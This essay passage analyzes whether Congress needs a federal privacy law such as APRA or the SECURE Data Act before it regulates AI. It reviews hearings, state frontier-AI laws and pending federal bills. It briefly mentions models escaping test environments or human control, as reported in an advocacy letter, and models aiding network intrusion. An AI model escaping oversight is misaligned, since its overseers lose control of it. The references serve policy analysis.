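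The law would have applied to some uses of a language model. If a company used the model to infer from a named person's posts that they were pregnant or depressed, the inference would have been covered data even though the posts were not. Conversations with the chatbot would also have been covered, because users give them directly to the company. Ordinary answers to ordinary questions would have been unaffected. Premise 1 therefore gives the argument little support in the case of language models, because McMorris Rodgers's own bill did not cover most of the personal information they learn from.

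The last case is a model that helps an attacker break into a company's network. The model would have learned how from code, technical manuals and reports of past vulnerabilities. APRA would not have covered this training data, because very little of it is personal data, and it would not have regulated the attacker's use of the model either. The April draft's assessments would not have helped, because they applied to algorithms that use personal data to make or assist decisions.

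A privacy law could still have limited the damage. APRA required companies to look for weaknesses in their systems, fix them, and dispose of data they no longer needed, which would leave a successful attacker with less to steal. It might also have helped a little with phishing, messages that trick people into giving up passwords. CDT warned that generative AI would make personalized phishing emails cheap and easy to write, and an attacker who cannot buy a profile of the target has less to personalize them with. But APRA treated business contact details on public websites, including names, job titles and email addresses, as public information, and those details are often enough for an attacker to start with.

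### Whether limits on data make AI worse

Some critics of privacy laws worry instead that the rules would cover too much. Models usually make worse predictions when they have fewer examples to learn from. Accuracy could fall most for small groups, who have few examples in the data to begin with. If face recognition companies could train only on images of people who had consented, and some groups consented less often, the systems might well become less accurate for those groups. A company also cannot easily check whether its model treats Black and white customers differently if it does not know which customers are Black.

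The objection is weak for language models, which could still have trained on public text. It is stronger for models that make predictions about individuals, but the bill allowed some of the more valuable uses. It permitted the use of personal data for medical research, and companies could use de-identified data to improve their products. De-identified records can still include a person's race, so a company could often have tested a model for bias without knowing who anyone was.

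More data does not always make a model fairer. Xerox chose not to use commuting time in its hiring predictions because it would have made hiring less fair, even though it would have made the predictions more accurate.

The critics have a better point about bias tests that need identifiable records. The April draft exempted such self-testing from its ban on discrimination, but the June bill dropped both the ban and the exemption, and its 17 permitted purposes don't include testing for bias. A company might have been able to justify the tests as compliance with civil rights law, but it would have been simpler for Congress to add bias testing to the list.

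## Whether a privacy law has to come before AI rules

A privacy law like APRA would have helped with some AI harms, but that doesn't settle whether Congress should have passed it first. It is unclear what McMorris Rodgers meant by "first". She could have meant that AI rules would not work without a privacy law, that a privacy law would do more good than any AI rule Congress could write, or that Congress had time for only one big technology bill and privacy had waited longest. These claims need different evidence. For example, a privacy bill could deserve floor time first even if AI rules would work without it.

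### Whether AI rules depend on a privacy law

At the hearing on October 18, 2023, all the witnesses supported a federal privacy law like ADPPA. Jon Leibowitz, who chaired the FTC from 2009 to 2013, came closest to saying that AI rules depend on one. The IAPP reported that he said the privacy law had to come before a federal AI law. He was milder in his written testimony, *Why Enacting a Bipartisan Federal Privacy Law Would Lay the Foundation* (2023), where he called privacy legislation a "critical first step" but wrote that Congress "can and should" work on a framework for AI at the same time.

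The witnesses disagreed mainly about whether to require outside audits of high-risk AI, which has little to do with privacy law. Victoria Espinel, who ran the software trade group BSA, wanted the law to require impact assessments for high-risk AI, but she opposed requiring companies to use outside auditors. She said such audits had no accredited body to do them and no agreed standard. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, worried about companies "grading their own homework". She wanted companies to publish their assessments before releasing a model. A privacy law would not have supplied the auditors or the standard, and Congress could have started on both without passing one.

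Several legislatures have since passed AI laws, some with a comprehensive privacy law in place and some without. Three of the laws below cover frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

| | Comprehensive privacy law | AI law |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | In effect since 2018 | AI Act, 2024 |
| California | Passed in 2018 | SB 53, on frontier AI, in force since January 2026 |
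| New York | None | RAISE Act, on frontier AI, takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois | None | SB 315, on frontier AI, takes effect in 2027 |
| US Congress | None | Take It Down Act, on intimate images, 2025 |

The EU and California passed privacy laws before AI rules, as McMorris Rodgers recommends, but this is weak evidence that the order matters. Privacy became a political issue well before AI did, so most places with both kinds of law would probably have passed the privacy law first anyway.

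New York and Illinois are better tests. In May, EPIC's *America needs a strong privacy law. The SECURE Data Act isn’t it* (Fitzgerald, 2026) listed 21 states with comprehensive privacy laws. The list included neither New York nor Illinois, and neither has passed such a law since. Illinois has a biometric law and New York has a children's data law, but both are much narrower. New York's RAISE Act requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Neither AI law has taken effect, so it is too early to say how well they work. But a developer can report that a model broke out of its test environment whether or not the state regulates personal data.

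Congress has done the same on a smaller scale. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. John Joyce, the Pennsylvania Republican who later sponsored the House privacy bill, praised it that week for "targeting a specific harm with a narrowly tailored law", according to the transcript in Hendrix's *US House Subcommittee Hosts Hearing on AI Regulation* (2025).

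The main frontier AI bills now before Congress do not appear to depend on a privacy law either. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. A privacy law would not change the result of an evaluation that tests, for example, whether a model can break into a company's network. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

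MONITOR and FRONTIER would both rely on independent organizations to check the models, so they would face Espinel's problem of who is qualified to do it. The lack of a privacy law would not be an obstacle for either.

Privacy law matters more when AI makes decisions about people. In *Safeguarding Data and Innovation*, the testimony Kak gave at the hearing, Kak and Myers West cite an Amsterdam Court of Appeals case about the automated hiring and firing of workers. The workers' side won by using the right, under EU privacy law, to see one's own data and get meaningful information about how a company uses it. Without that right, a worker would struggle to show that the software had made a mistake. A privacy law would save Congress some drafting, but rules on automated decisions could work without one, because an AI law could include the same right.

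### Whether privacy is the most useful place to start

Kak made the strongest case that a privacy law would do the most good. "Data privacy regulation is AI regulation," she and Myers West wrote. Their best example was the Italian privacy regulator, which banned ChatGPT in March 2023, about four months after its release, over the mass collection of personal data. The regulator lifted the ban about a month later, after OpenAI had given users more information and a way to keep their conversations out of training. The EU was still negotiating its AI Act, but Italy could already act under privacy law, while American regulators had no comparable law.

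The example shows that regulators can quickly apply a general privacy law to a product that did not exist when the law was written. It also shows the kind of change such a law tends to produce. Italians got better disclosure and an opt-out, but the ban did not make ChatGPT's answers more accurate or restrict what people could use it for.

According to the IAPP, Kak thought that ADPPA's protections and regulators' existing powers would be an adequate baseline against AI harms, and that Congress might not need a separate AI law. Leibowitz pointed out that three of the five principles in the White House's plan for AI (data privacy, safe and effective systems, and protection from algorithmic discrimination) were already core parts of ADPPA, but he thought existing law was inadequate to deal with the misuse of AI and that Congress would eventually have to write an AI law anyway. For instance,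 it was not clear that the FTC's authority over commerce would cover every deceptive deepfake.

Kak said that the idea of building new frameworks for AI from scratch "serves to delay", and that it gives the largest companies more influence over the result. This was a fair worry a month after Schumer had invited their chief executives to the Capitol. But putting privacy first could also delay AI rules, since more than three years later Congress still has not passed the privacy law.

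Others agreed with Kak about the order but wanted a different privacy law. Pugh and Ward, in *What does AI need?*, a 2023 opinion piece, called a privacy and security law the "logical foundational step". They did not want it to become specific to AI, which they thought was best left to separate frameworks. R Street, in *The Biden administration’s latest executive order*, called a privacy law an "essential step" toward limiting AI's privacy and national security risks, and wanted Congress to set the limits so that agencies would not stretch their existing powers. Pugh and Ward's law would leave much more for a later AI law to do than Kak's would, so on their view it matters more how long that later law takes.

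In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Knowledge, sent Senate leaders their minimum demands for a federal AI law. They wanted binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. They also mentioned whistleblower protections and rules to keep children safe with chatbots, but not a privacy law. The letter was about the most advanced models, so these groups may well still want a privacy law. However, they evidently did not think Congress had to pass one before dealing with models that escape human control, which they said had happened that summer.

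Whether privacy is the most useful first step depends on what Congress is trying to prevent. A privacy law could be the right start if the concern is a lender misusing location data, but it would be a strange first response to the risks in the September letter.

### Congress's calendar

The best argument for privacy first, at least in 2023, was that the privacy law was ready and the AI law was not. Leibowitz said in his testimony about the best approach to AI, "I doubt we know that yet," and he thought a comprehensive AI law could be several years away. But the committee had already approved ADPPA, and he thought passing a privacy law "should not take that long". He was right that an AI law could take years, but he underestimated how long a privacy law would take.

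APRA got through its subcommittee in May 2024, and the full committee was due to vote on June 27, but the vote never took place. Kerry describes several sources of opposition. Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise reportedly warned McMorris Rodgers not to bring the bill before the committee. Brett Guthrie, who later succeeded her as chair, also reportedly opposed it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the commerce committee, objected to letting individuals sue. The bill had also lost Democratic support because of the civil rights cuts.

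Trahan and Pallone later said that Republican leaders had killed the bill under pressure from large technology companies. Joyce told a hearing only that agreement had been hard to reach "even among members on the same side of the aisle". In these statements, none of the three blamed AI for taking up Congress's time. Although McMorris Rodgers chaired the committee and had made privacy a priority, the bill failed for much the same reasons that privacy bills had been failing for years.

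In May 2025, before Congress had passed either a privacy law or a federal AI law, Republicans on her former committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to a large budget bill. Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said they were "putting the cart before the horse", because Congress had no federal framework to replace the state laws. Jay Obernolte, McMorris Rodgers's co-author on the 2023 op-ed, said nobody wanted the ban to last ten years and that he would prefer months. He saw it as a way to get everyone to negotiate. Trahan doubted that this would work, since a patchwork of state privacy laws had not pushed Congress into passing a federal one. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. The White House issued an AI framework in March 2026, when there was still no federal privacy law.

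Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who had testified in favor of the ban, made a narrower version of the privacy-first argument the following spring. He said anyone wanting to address the patchwork of state AI rules would "probably need to deal with this problem first", meaning privacy, according to Roll Call's *GOP data privacy bill tries again to set national standard*. This is plausible, because both bills would reopen the fight over preemption. But Congress can regulate AI without settling that fight. The three frontier AI bills of December 2026 would all leave stronger state laws in place.

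### The SECURE Data Act

House Republicans introduced their own privacy bill, the SECURE Data Act, on April 21, 2026. Its sponsor, Joyce, had led the Republican working group that wrote it. Guthrie said that comparing it with McMorris Rodgers's effort was "apples and oranges", because she had needed a bill that a Democratic Senate and president could accept.

The bill is much weaker than APRA on data minimization. It limits companies to collecting what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed, while APRA tied collection to a requested service or a permitted purpose. Under the bill, a company could apparently list AI training in its privacy policy and collect data for it, though it would need consent for sensitive data.

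At the subcommittee's June 3 hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC said that every soccer team her eight-year-old son joins makes her download a new app, and she can either accept the terms or not use it. She asked whether she was supposed to tell him he couldn't play because she didn't want her data used to train AI systems (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*, 2026). Pallone called the rule "notice and consent by a different name". In its *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce defended the rule as workable because states such as Kentucky and Texas already use the same standard, and warned that stricter rules could impede innovation.

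The SECURE Data Act would not let individuals sue, whereas APRA would have allowed some private lawsuits. The FTC and state attorneys general would enforce the new bill, but only after giving a company 45 days' notice of a violation. APRA would have displaced state privacy laws while preserving listed kinds of state law. The SECURE Data Act would displace any state law that "relates to" its provisions, a phrase that courts usually read broadly. Fitzgerald lists Colorado's AI Act and California's rules on automated decisions among the laws it would override. Courts spare laws with only a remote connection to the federal one, so some laws on her list may survive. But if she is right about those two, passing this privacy law first would leave some Americans with fewer protections against AI than they have now.

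The bill would do more than the last version of APRA in one respect, by letting people opt out of profiling that companies use to make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on them. It would also give some protection to people in states without a privacy law. According to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *CMT Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Establishing a Federal Data Privacy Law*, Fitzgerald called the bill weaker than the weakest state law, and Obernolte replied that the weakest state standard was no standard at all. His reply is fair for states without a law, but Maryland residents, for example, would lose a ban on the sale of their sensitive data.

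Business groups supported the bill. Kate Goodloe of BSA told the subcommittee that 22 states had comprehensive privacy laws and that 21 of them shared the bill's structure. Like McMorris Rodgers, Guthrie linked the issue to China, saying that the United States was competing with China to innovate and not with Europe to regulate. But even some Republicans had doubts about how the bill handles consent. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's permission before sharing their data, and Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often scrolls through privacy policies and automatically clicks "yes", according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026).

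The bill was still pending in committee in late August, with 11 sponsors, all Republicans, according to LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026). In September Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the IAPP called the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive privacy law by the end of the year "vanishingly small". He explained in Quinlan's *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* that few working days were left, no bipartisan privacy bill had momentum, and Congress had competing priorities, including catastrophic AI risk.

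That last reason is close to what McMorris Rodgers feared in 2023. But the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had not reached the House floor by mid-September either, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Setting AI legislation aside also would not have made Democrats support the SECURE Data Act.

In 2023, privacy legislation had been closer to ready than AI legislation, but that was no longer clearly true. Detailed frontier AI bills now existed, and the leading privacy bill had only one party behind it. Obernolte co-sponsored the SECURE Data Act in April, and in July he introduced the original FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its co-sponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He did not wait for the privacy bill to pass before introducing the AI bill,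 which called for independent audits and incident reports from frontier developers.

The SECURE Data Act will expire unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January, when Democrats take control. Pallone said at the June hearing that he still saw a bipartisan compromise like ADPPA or APRA as the only way to protect Americans' privacy.
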